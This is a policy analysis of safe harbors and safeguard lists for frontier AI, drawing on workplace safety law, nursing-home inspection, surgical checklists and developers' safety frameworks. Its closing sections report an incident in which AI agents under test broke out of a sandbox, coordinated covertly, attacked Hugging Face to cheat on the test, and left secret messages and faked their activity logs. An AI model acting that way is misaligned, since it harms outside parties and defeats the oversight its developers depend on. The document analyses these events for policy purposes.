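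The calculation assumes that injured people always sue, that courts never make mistakes and that the state catches everyone who skips the list. Relaxing the first assumption strengthens the case for a mandate. If only half the victims of carelessness could prove their case, even the wealthy company would expect to pay just $10 million in damages if it did nothing, so it would have no financial reason to spend $10 million on both precautions.

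The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and when regulation would be expensive to run. Regulation works better, he argued, when companies can't pay for the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Frontier AI developers know more about their risks than the state does, which favors liability. But the damage from a catastrophe could exceed their assets, and victims may struggle to prove what caused it, which favors regulation.

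Shavell concluded that using both regulation and liability is often best, and that following regulations shouldn't generally protect a company from liability. Regulators don't know every company's situation, so some companies ought to do more than the rules require, and liability gives them a reason to. In the example, an enforced list improves the behavior of the company that can't pay, which leads to the $16 million result, and negligence law makes the wealthy company go further, which leads to the $14 million result. A safe harbor would lose the $14 million result without improving the $16 million one.

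### When a voluntary safe harbor helps

On these figures, a voluntary safe harbor does some good only when a company has between $300 million and $500 million. Under negligence law alone, a company with $350 million would do nothing, because its expected loss would be $7 million and full care would cost $10 million. If following the list gave it immunity, it would pay $6 million to avoid that loss, and the cost to society would fall from $20 million to $16 million. A richer company would have taken full care without the safe harbor, and a poorer one wouldn't pay even for the list.

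This is the most favorable case for proposals like Ohio's, which reward companies for joining but don't require them to. It applies only if the legislature can't or won't make the list compulsory. An enforced list would bring the $350 million company to the same level of precaution without giving anyone immunity. Companies with more than $400 million would still face liability, so they would also add the further measure, which would cost $4 million and reduce their expected damages by more than that.

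Most frontier developers are much richer than this, but their disasters could also be larger. A $300 million precaution that cuts the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point prevents $1 billion of expected damage, so it is clearly worthwhile. But a developer with $20 billion in assets would reduce its own expected loss by only $200 million, so it wouldn't buy the precaution. For harms on that scale, even a wealthy developer is in the same position as the company that can't pay. This strengthens the case for requiring safeguards, but it isn't a reason for lawmakers to remove the developer's remaining liability.

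### Do developers need protection?

Supporters of safe harbors argue that an open-ended duty leads companies to take too many precautions or keep useful products off the market. According to the RISE Act's findings, unclear liability "impedes the responsible integration" of AI into professional work. Senator Lummis's office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that legal uncertainty discourages investment.

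Vague duties can make companies too careful, but only under certain conditions. If the example included a third measure that cost $3 million and cut the chance of disaster from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, it would prevent only $2 million of expected damage, so reasonable care wouldn't require it. But if a court would wrongly treat it as necessary, a company that skipped it would face $4 million in expected damages (0.004 × $1 billion). The company would buy it only if it thought the chance of that mistake was above 75 percent. If it did buy it, society would lose $1 million, half of what it loses when a safe harbor leads the wealthy company to stop at the list.

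Frontier developers release new models and agents quickly, so they don't seem especially overcautious. Overcaution is a more plausible worry for smaller companies that make tools for doctors or lawyers, the market the RISE Act covers.

Another argument for a safe harbor is that the promise of certainty brings companies into a scheme they would otherwise ignore. Senator McNerney's office said SB 813's standards would be voluntary, but certified developers could get legal protection. Yet many companies signed the EU code, which makes it simpler to show compliance with the AI Act but gives no protection from injury claims. And the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed SB 813 when it still offered an almost complete defense. Both objected that the certifying bodies left out industry. The chamber also complained that nobody had defined "heightened care" or "significant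 harm", and a safe harbor with such vague conditions offers little certainty.

Supporters also doubt that judges and juries can assess technical precautions. Academics and civil society experts who backed SB 813 argued that independent specialists could keep standards up to date in a field that changes too quickly for ordinary agencies. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts regularly decide what care a company should have taken. They added that a developer could already use compliance with a certifier's good standards as evidence, and that injured people shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier's standards were poor.

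The lawyers have the stronger argument, because a safe harbor doesn't keep technical questions out of court. Under SB 3444, a jury might have had to decide whether a developer consciously ignored a serious danger, whether two models differed materially in risk, and whether the developer had followed its protocol. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations said that even SB 813's weaker presumption could lead to more complex court proceedings, and estimated that staffing one day in court costs about $10,500.

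### Would companies really stop at the list?

Critics argue that immunity removes a company's reason to do more than the list requires. The Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a "check-the-box" approach, in which certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers. It added that companies using certified products would have a reason not to look, since ignorance would make it harder to prove that they caused harm intentionally. SB 3444 would have created a similar incentive. Its shield would have covered carelessness, and a developer that never investigates a danger may be merely careless, while one that knowingly ignores it may be reckless.

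The calculation above leaves out a company's other reasons to avoid a disaster, such as losing customers, staff or investors. The further measure costs $4 million and cuts the chance of disaster by 0.6 percentage points, so a company with full immunity would still buy it if a disaster would cost the company more than about $667 million ($4 million ÷ 0.006) in these other ways. According to Transformer, investors were about to value Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026. A 0.1% fall in that value would cost them $900 million. A safe harbor might therefore not lead the largest developers to drop a precaution as cheap as this one.

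Reputation is a less reliable incentive than liability, though. It works only if people find out that a particular model contributed to the harm, and lawsuits are one of the main ways they find out, because courts can make a company hand over its internal documents. A shield that ends most lawsuits would also make it harder to identify careless companies. A company's loss of reputation also doesn't compensate anyone who was injured.

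The other main criticism is that companies should have to do more than publish documents to get immunity. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability, told Munis that SB 3444 offered near-total protection in return for "a very weak requirement". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law doesn't usually require proof of intent or recklessness when companies engage in highly dangerous activities. She thought it would be very hard to prove that a company intended harm involving AI.

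When Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026, SB 53 already required the large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, so Illinois would have given them immunity largely for documents they had to write anyway. And because each developer wrote its own protocol, it didn't have to include the $6 million list from the example. With only the rule on recklessness in its way, it could have spent $500,000 on a protocol that left the chance of disaster at 2 percent. The cost to society would then have been $20.5 million, more than if the company had done nothing.

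The case for deliberately giving frontier developers a safe harbor is weak. Legislatures can require a list without granting immunity in return, as California, New York and Illinois have done. The case is stronger where lawmakers can't agree on a mandate, outside experts keep the list up to date, and a company loses its protection if it ignores a danger it knows about.

Insurance might work better than an enforced list when a company can't pay for all the harm it could cause. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Politico that requiring AI companies to carry insurance would be "a decent step", since insurers would then try to work out how large the risks are, as PPC Land reports. Suppose the $300 million company in the example had to insure against the full $1 billion. An insurer that could see the company's precautions might charge about $20 million if the company took none,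 $10 million if it followed only the list, and very little if it also took precautions beyond the list. The company would then do both, and the cost to society would be $14 million, compared with $16 million under an enforced list.

That result depends on insurers being able to tell a thorough test from a quick one, which is difficult when they have few claims to learn from. Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest losses. In the nuclear industry, a federal law created pools of insurance money from the major companies. These pools paid roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident. Weil warns against having the government cover AI's most extreme risks without also regulating them. He points out that scientists don't yet agree on which rules would prevent AI disasters, whereas they have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear ones.

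## What have lists done in other fields?

Legislators in other fields have combined safeguard lists with general duties for decades. Two workplace safety laws show how courts can treat an employer that followed the list and still endangered its workers. Researchers have measured the effects of lists in nursing homes, operating rooms, factories and computer networks, but most of their methods leave the results uncertain.

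### When an employer knows the standard is too weak

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires every employer to comply with the specific standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues. The Act's general duty clause also requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges, Congress wanted OSHA to rely mainly on specific standards. Under an OSHA regulation, an employer that meets a standard also satisfies the general duty, but only for the condition or practice that the standard covers.

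A dispute over that regulation began at a General Dynamics tank factory in Detroit. Workers there used a solvent to clean up oil inside M-1 tanks. The solvent's vapor is heavier than air, collects in enclosed spaces and can displace the oxygen. OSHA's standard limited workers' average exposure to 1,000 parts per million over an eight-hour shift.

A worker's average exposure can be within the limit even when the peak is dangerous. If a worker spent five minutes in vapor at 90,000 parts per million and breathed clean air for the rest of an eight-hour shift, the average would be about 940 (90,000 × 5 ÷ 480). When OSHRC decided the case, it noted that exposure to between 50,000 and 100,000 parts per million can make the heart beat erratically.

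In July 1983, two workers poured five gallons of solvent into a tank while a driver was still inside. The rotating turret blocked his way out and he lost consciousness. In September, another worker poured in a few gallons, ventilated the tank for about 45 minutes, climbed back in and collapsed. He spent six days in the hospital. OSHA accused the company of violating both the solvent standard and the general duty clause. An administrative judge found no proof that anyone's exposure had exceeded the limit. He then dismissed the general duty charge too, because a specific standard already dealt with the solvent.

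Judge Buckley (1987), in *International Union v. General Dynamics Land Systems Division*, rejected that reasoning for the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had made the two duties separate, and OSHA couldn't cancel one of them by regulation. An employer can normally rely on a standard for the hazard it addresses. But if the employer knows that the standard won't protect its workers, it has to do more, "no matter how faithfully he observes that standard". The court sent the case back for a decision on the facts, including what General Dynamics had known. To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA had to show that:

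- the workplace contained a hazard
- the employer or its industry recognized the hazard
- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm
- a feasible precaution would have removed or materially reduced it.

OSHRC ruled against the company in September 1991, eight years after the worker collapsed. The union had filed three formal complaints about the solvent before the collapse. The company's own safety bulletin had told workers to use no more than a pint in enclosed spaces without ventilation, but workers and supervisors almost totally ignored that limit. The company could feasibly have tested the air, and it later switched to soap and water. OSHRC set the penalty at $900 and decided that the company hadn't broken the law willfully, because it had made genuine attempts to reduce the danger.

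Under an AI law of this kind, a developer that ran a required hacking test would normally meet its general duty for hacking. It would lose that protection if its engineers had told managers that the test missed most of the dangerous skills. In the boiler example, the developer would lose because none of its three tests dealt with pressure overrides and the memo proves it knew about them.

The court's rule makes an employer safer from liability if it doesn't find out how bad the standard is. OSHRC reduced this problem by also considering what General Dynamics should have recognized. The small penalty is a separate problem, because a company could rationally ignore a general duty if breaking it costs $900.

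### A code that shifts the burden of proof

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also combines broad duties with detailed guidance. Employers must protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors only have to prove that the work created a risk of injury, not identify a specific breach, according to Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability*. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, can approve codes of practice that explain how to meet the duties. It needs a minister's consent to approve or revise a code, but not a new act of Parliament.

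An employer doesn't commit an offense just by departing from an approved code. But if prosecutors prove in a criminal trial that it departed from a relevant part of the code, the court must treat that point as proved against the employer, unless the employer shows that it met the legal requirement in another way. For example, if a code called for a metal guard around a blade, an employer could instead use a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near, but if prosecuted, it would have to show that the sensor met the requirement.

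This arrangement would suit frontier AI in one respect, because developers hold most of the evidence about their own tests. Suppose an approved code called for two months of elicitation and a developer used a faster automated method. A prosecutor would only have to prove that the developer hadn't followed the code, and the developer would have to show that its method was good enough. A developer with a better method could use it without waiting for anyone to revise the code. The EU's AI Act puts a similar burden on companies that don't follow its code of practice.

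The British rule applies only in criminal cases, so it doesn't help an injured worker who sues. It also depends on the regulator knowing enough to write a sensible code. If the code called for a useless test, a developer that used a good one instead would have to spend time and money defending it.

### Nursing homes with 31 standards or more than 500

The two workplace laws show how a list can serve as a minimum standard in court, but not whether a longer or more precise list makes anyone safer. Nursing home regulation provides some evidence on that question. In 1987, Australia introduced 31 broad standards, including one that staff should respect residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and state rules brought the total to over a thousand for most inspectors.

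Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found that inspectors applied vague rules more consistently than precise ones. The researchers compared their own Australian study with earlier American ones and drew on observations of 103 inspections in the two countries.

| Place | Who rated the homes | How far they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Australian states | A government team and an independent nurse during the same visit, 50 homes | Total scores had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect |
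| Wisconsin | State and federal teams about 30 days apart, 20 homes | Both teams cited only 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts | Two teams at the same time, 13 homes | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee | Two state teams a day apart, 21 homes | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

Even on the "homelike environment" standard, the Australian team and the nurse gave the same rating in 88 percent of homes before they compared notes.

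Part of the gap comes from how agreement was measured. The American figures count only violations, whereas the Australian figures also include standards that a home met. Suppose two inspectors each check 500 standards and cite 20 violations, 10 of them the same. They agree on 480 of the 500 standards, or 96 percent, but on only 10 of the 30 violations that at least one of them cited, or 33 percent. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Australian raters agreed about failures as readily as about successes.

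Braithwaite and Braithwaite attribute the result to how inspectors coped with a thousand rules, which no one could keep in mind. American inspectors formed a general impression of a home and then searched for rules to cite. One inspector said that they used about 10 percent of the rules repeatedly. When one inspector cited a rule for a problem, another could easily cite a different rule or none. The long list therefore increased inspectors' discretion, which its supporters had wanted to reduce.

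Managers could also use detailed instructions to work out what to prepare. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. One administrator said it was possible to "achieve paper compliance without real compliance". Inspectors who followed the instructions could also miss neglect. In a New York trial, an inspector discovered poor treatment of a bedsore by watching the care. The instructions called only for a look at the patient's chart, so the evaluators classed the discovery as a departure from them.

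The Australian standards had other advantages besides brevity. Inspectors discussed the evidence on every standard, talked to residents and explained their ratings to the managers, and 93 percent of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. A legislature that copied the 31 vague sentences without the training and discussion might get much worse results.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their conclusion "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and flawed. Inspectors can also agree on a rating that is wrong. American inspectors watched nurses give out medicine and often found error rates of 10 percent or more. Australian inspectors missed such errors because their first visits didn't look that closely. The comparison weakens the case for very long lists, but it doesn't show that Australian residents were safer.

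### One surgical checklist, two results

Surgery provides better evidence about safety itself, because researchers can count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in three stages: before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and checks whether it has given any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

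*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

These hospitals did much more than hand out a form. Each had a local leader and the support of its administrators. The researchers told the local teams where their care was deficient, sent them a training video, held a teleconference with each team and visited every site. Staff had to introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong.

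The researchers also tracked six safety measures, and the results suggest that completing items doesn't fully explain the drop in complications. One hospital already carried out all six for 94 percent of its patients and didn't improve on that, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Another didn't complete all six for any patient, before or after, but its complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. That hospital had started giving antibiotics on time to 96 percent of the patients who needed them, up from 30 percent. A few items may therefore account for most of the improvement there, while better teamwork might explain the improvement at the first hospital.

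The study had no comparison group, so something else might have caused part of the improvement. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams still knew about the study.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals during the three months before and three months after each hospital adopted the checklist.

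| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hospital study: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight-hospital study: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the checklist had no effect. The data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, which rules out a benefit close to the one in the eight hospitals. Like the earlier study, this one had no separate comparison group, and hospital billing and administrative records can miss complications.

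### Did Ontario's hospitals really use it?

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which draws on his editorial about the study.

Later evidence from elsewhere supports that doubt. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynecological operations with the patients' records. According to the records, staff completed 89 percent of the checklist items, but the video showed 47 percent. All 45 teams held the checklist's first two discussions, so a regulator that only asked whether those discussions happened would have recorded perfect compliance. The operations all took place in one room, so the figures might not be typical.

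A hospital can also improve its forms without improving its surgery. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* describes how a Croatian hospital raised the average completeness of its forms from 78.3 to 94.7 percent through a letter from the director, meetings between managers and department heads, and an audit. But a complete form can't show whether the team carried out the checks it recorded.

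Poor use is a plausible explanation for Ontario's result, but it isn't the only one. Urbach and colleagues point out that the province didn't require formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational program or special effort. They also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39 percent of operations, and where deaths fell only among those patients. But staff are probably more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, so the difference may partly reflect which patients got the full checklist. Another possible explanation for Ontario's result is that the eight-hospital study overestimated the checklist's effect.

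Both studies examined nearly the same list, so its wording can't explain much of the difference in results. The eight hospitals tried to change how teams worked, whereas Ontario's policy required each hospital to report a number it calculated itself. A legislature that requires AI developers to publish how many of their models passed a hacking test might also get high numbers without making the models safer.

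### When companies write their own plans

SB 53 is more like a group of American pollution laws than a surgical checklist. These laws require a factory to study how it uses toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing them. They generally don't set how much the factory must cut or require it to carry out the plan. Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared toxic releases at about 31,000 manufacturing plants in the fourteen states with such laws and in states without them.

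Plants that had to write plans reduced their releases more than other plants did, by roughly 30 percent. The difference faded after about six years, possibly because managers had used up the cheap improvements and the plans had become routine.

The figures come from the companies' own reports to the federal government. Plants only had to report a chemical if they used more than a threshold amount, so some of the apparent reduction could have come from plants dropping just below it. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from other states in ways the comparison didn't account for. Still, this is the best evidence that a list of subjects can change what companies do, even if the state doesn't dictate the answers.

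A factory has a financial reason to act on its plan that an AI developer may lack, because toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of. If a plan costs $20,000 to write and reveals a leak that wastes $50,000 of solvent a year, the company gains by fixing the leak even if no inspector reads the plan. A thorough hacking test rarely pays for itself. Developers do gain when a test reveals a fault that would annoy customers, so planning is more likely to improve reliability than to prevent rare disasters.

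### Lists of security controls

Computer security is the field closest to frontier AI, and some of its lists apply directly to protecting model weights. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on access, and protection against malware. Organizations can get a basic certificate by answering a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. A higher certificate requires a technical test of their systems.

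According to the government, organizations with Cyber Essentials make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. But careful organizations are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose careful companies make 8 claims a year for every 1,000 policies and careless ones make 100, with or without a certificate. If only the careful companies apply, certified companies will make 92 percent fewer claims even though the certificate has prevented none. The certificate probably does prevent some claims, because the controls block common attacks, but we can't tell from this figure how many. A better study would follow similar companies over time and compare those that had to get certified, for example to win a government contract, with those that didn't.

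The update rule shows how a precise item can stay current. When a fix for a serious flaw is released, companies must install it within 14 days. Software makers keep finding new flaws, so the required work changes every month even though the rule's wording stays the same. Lawmakers could write AI rules similarly, for example by requiring developers to test for any dangerous ability within 30 days of an official warning about it. This would require an office that issues good warnings.

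California used a security list to set a minimum standard for its duty of care. State law requires businesses to protect personal information with reasonable security but doesn't say exactly what that means. In the *California Data Breach Report* (2016), Attorney General Kamala Harris described the Center for Internet Security's 20 controls as a minimum and wrote that failing to implement all the controls that apply to an organization "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

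Her statement gave businesses a clear warning without promising that implementing the 20 controls would always be enough. But it was the view of the state's chief enforcer, not a statute, so courts could disagree. Ohio's data security statute recognizes the same controls but uses them to protect companies, which shows that lawmakers can use one list as either a minimum standard or a legal defense. The report gives no evidence on whether the statement led to fewer breaches.

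An attorney general could say something similar about frontier AI, but only for precautions that experts broadly accept. "A developer that stores its weights unencrypted lacks reasonable security" would be easy to defend. A minimum of 200 hours of hacking tests would be much harder to defend, because nobody has shown that 200 hours is better than 100 or enough for the next model.

### What made the difference

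Precisely worded lists haven't reliably worked better than vague ones. Australia's vague standards produced consistent ratings. Deaths fell sharply when eight hospitals used a checklist with precise items, but not when hospitals in Ontario did. The studies measured different things and none was a randomized trial, so any pattern is tentative. But a few conditions seem to matter more than the wording.

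| Condition that seemed to help | Where it appeared | Does it exist in frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the hazard and know what reduces it | Antibiotics before surgery; software updates | Largely for protecting weights, much less for finding dangerous abilities |
| Somebody outside the organization examines the work itself | Australian inspectors talked to residents | The EU can evaluate models; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
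| The people doing the work use the list to think and talk | The eight surgical teams | It depends on the developer |
| Doing it well saves money | Pollution plans | Sometimes, but a thorough test can delay a release |
| Somebody can count the results | Deaths after surgery; pounds of chemicals | Hardly at all for catastrophes |

Lawmakers can copy the surgical checklist only so far, because the dangers of frontier AI are poorly understood. Doctors knew that timely antibiotics prevent infections before anyone put them on a list, so the list only had to make sure that patients got them. Frontier developers often don't know which test would reveal a danger, and a list that reminds them to look won't give them that knowledge.

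Outside scrutiny is easier to copy, though it would take a different form. A nursing-home inspector can ask residents how staff treat them, but an AI inspector checking safeguards against a future attack has no victims to interview. The inspector would have to examine the model, repeat some of the tests and talk to the engineers. The surgical video suggests that reading the developer's records wouldn't be enough.

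A more serious problem is that results are hard to count. Researchers in Ontario studied more than 200,000 operations and still couldn't tell whether a small fall in deaths was real. AI regulators will have far fewer events. If serious AI accidents happen at random, once every five years on average, and a new list halves the rate, the expected number over ten years falls from two to one. But there is still about a 39 percent chance of at least as many accidents in the ten years after the list as in the ten years before it. Legislators could therefore repeal a good list because of bad luck, or keep a useless one because no serious accident has happened yet.

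This makes the legal rules around a list more important than they are in surgery. A general duty like OSHA's can apply to a single danger a company knows about, even before there are statistics on it. Under the British rule on approved codes, a company has to justify an unusual method when prosecutors challenge it, even if nobody has been hurt. Both rules give a company a reason to look beyond the list's wording, though neither shows lawmakers whether the list itself is any good.

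Regulators could also count near misses, which are more common than catastrophes. But SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most events in which nobody is hurt, so counting near misses would require broader reporting. A rise in reports might also only mean that companies had become more honest.

Another option is to plant dangers and check whether the tests on the list find them. An independent laboratory could train 20 models to have a hidden hacking skill, mix them with harmless models and give them all to a developer's testers. If the tests performed as they did in the earlier hacking example, the quick one would find about 6 of the 20 and the thorough one about 18. A regulator could see that difference in weeks, without waiting for an attack. Planted skills may be easier or harder to find than skills a model picks up in ordinary training, so the laboratory would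 have to keep changing how it hides them.

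## How have AI developers treated their lists so far?

Large AI developers have mostly written the documents on their lists. Researchers have found much less public evidence that they take the expensive precautions, such as protecting their models from theft. Most of this evidence concerns voluntary promises, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Since then, two events at OpenAI have tested the law. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and in July OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company.

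### How researchers scored the developers

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House on matters such as testing, security and sharing information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score the companies on public evidence that they kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five averaged about 54 percent (0.17 × 16 ÷ 5).

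A zero meant only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company protected its weights. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, since doing so could help a thief. A company that publishes a safety report, by contrast, creates public evidence by publishing it. Scoring on public evidence probably exaggerates the difference in scores between cheap and costly items, but it also shows how little outsiders can check about the costly ones.

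*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent.

Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability level at which the company would pause development, and a systematic search for unknown dangers. The first two would restrict what a company can do later, and the third takes skilled staff. A framework could leave out all three and still have something under each of SB 53's ten headings. But the companies had promised these frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul and wrote them before SB 53 took effect, so the low scores don't show that the law made frameworks vague.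 The scores also depend on criteria that no law required the companies to meet.

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for practices resembling the measures in the third draft of the EU code. Their report, *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, quotes the relevant passages but doesn't assess whether anyone complied. A passage from one company can show that a measure is practical, but not that it is common or that the company did what it wrote.

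Companies also seem to be retreating from their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine leading developers twice a year. Its last AI Safety Index before the July attack found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if certain dangers came close, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

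This is what one would expect if a list led developers to drop precautions it didn't require, but competition could explain it just as well. In April 2025, months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to count each developer's checkable promises before and after January 2026, and find out why the developer dropped any of them.

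### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's framework required. Those safeguards are meant to prevent misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

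The dispute is about a table in the framework. One column lists the safeguards for each level of danger. For High cybersecurity ability, it requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and lists no further condition. The column beside it describes the danger that a model could get past OpenAI's monitoring if it combined hacking skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

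OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. In the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it would clarify the intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

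The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the text, because the column that sets out the requirements contains no such condition. Zach Stein-Perlman had also written, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. One reader's passing remark shows that the connection was apparent before anyone had a legal reason to argue about it, though it doesn't settle what the framework means. But OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, since the explanation of a danger can help show when a safeguard is meant to apply.

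OpenAI's defense also relied on a condition that it couldn't measure well. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had used substitutes, along with the judgment of its own experts. The evidence in the system card points both ways:

- OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Testers from the US government saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours.
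- In an outside test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges.

If the safeguards were required, OpenAI probably hadn't met the standard. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

An honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI, because the good-faith exception in AGORA's copy of SB 53 covers only misleading statements, not the duty to comply with a framework. OpenAI's statement that it was "confident in our compliance" could therefore be lawful even if a court later found the company had broken its framework.

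A court would first have to decide who bears the risk of unclear wording. In contract law, judges often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The same rule would make sense for frameworks, because otherwise a developer could write an unclear promise and later choose the meaning that suits it.

No court has yet had to decide. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and the claim doesn't appear to have led to public enforcement action by early December. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

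The case fits the worry that SB 53 makes vague promises safer for developers than specific ones. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" protection against misalignment, the Midas Project would have had little to complain about. Yet OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence before SB 53 became law, and its planned correction would make the promise narrower but also clearer. Nothing in the public record shows whether the company misunderstood its own document or looked for a way around it.

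### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. It ran the models as agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet.

The sandbox had access to an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents had used this service in May to message one another, which nobody had intended. In early July, agents compromised the service and caused an outage. Agents then found another unknown flaw in it, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

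Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. According to Mission Local, outside investigators from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the attack as its most severe known case of this kind.

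The attack is a useful test of a safeguard list because it involved autonomous hacking, loss of control and models getting around oversight, all of which legislators had worried about. It also happened during a safety test, which a list would normally encourage. A regulator that only asked whether OpenAI had tested its models for hacking would have learned that it had, but would have missed the danger.

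### Did OpenAI have to report it?

OpenAI probably didn't have to report the attack under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the facts known in July with the act's four kinds of critical safety incident and found that three clearly didn't apply.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Did OpenAI have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
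| Access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury | No known injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Damage apparently far below $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no known injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents got past the controls, and there is later evidence of deception | Disputed |

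For the fourth kind, the model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that this had happened, noting that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task and that public reports didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report in late August supplied some of the missing evidence, which makes deception much easier to argue. According to Mission Local, the report described agents that left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

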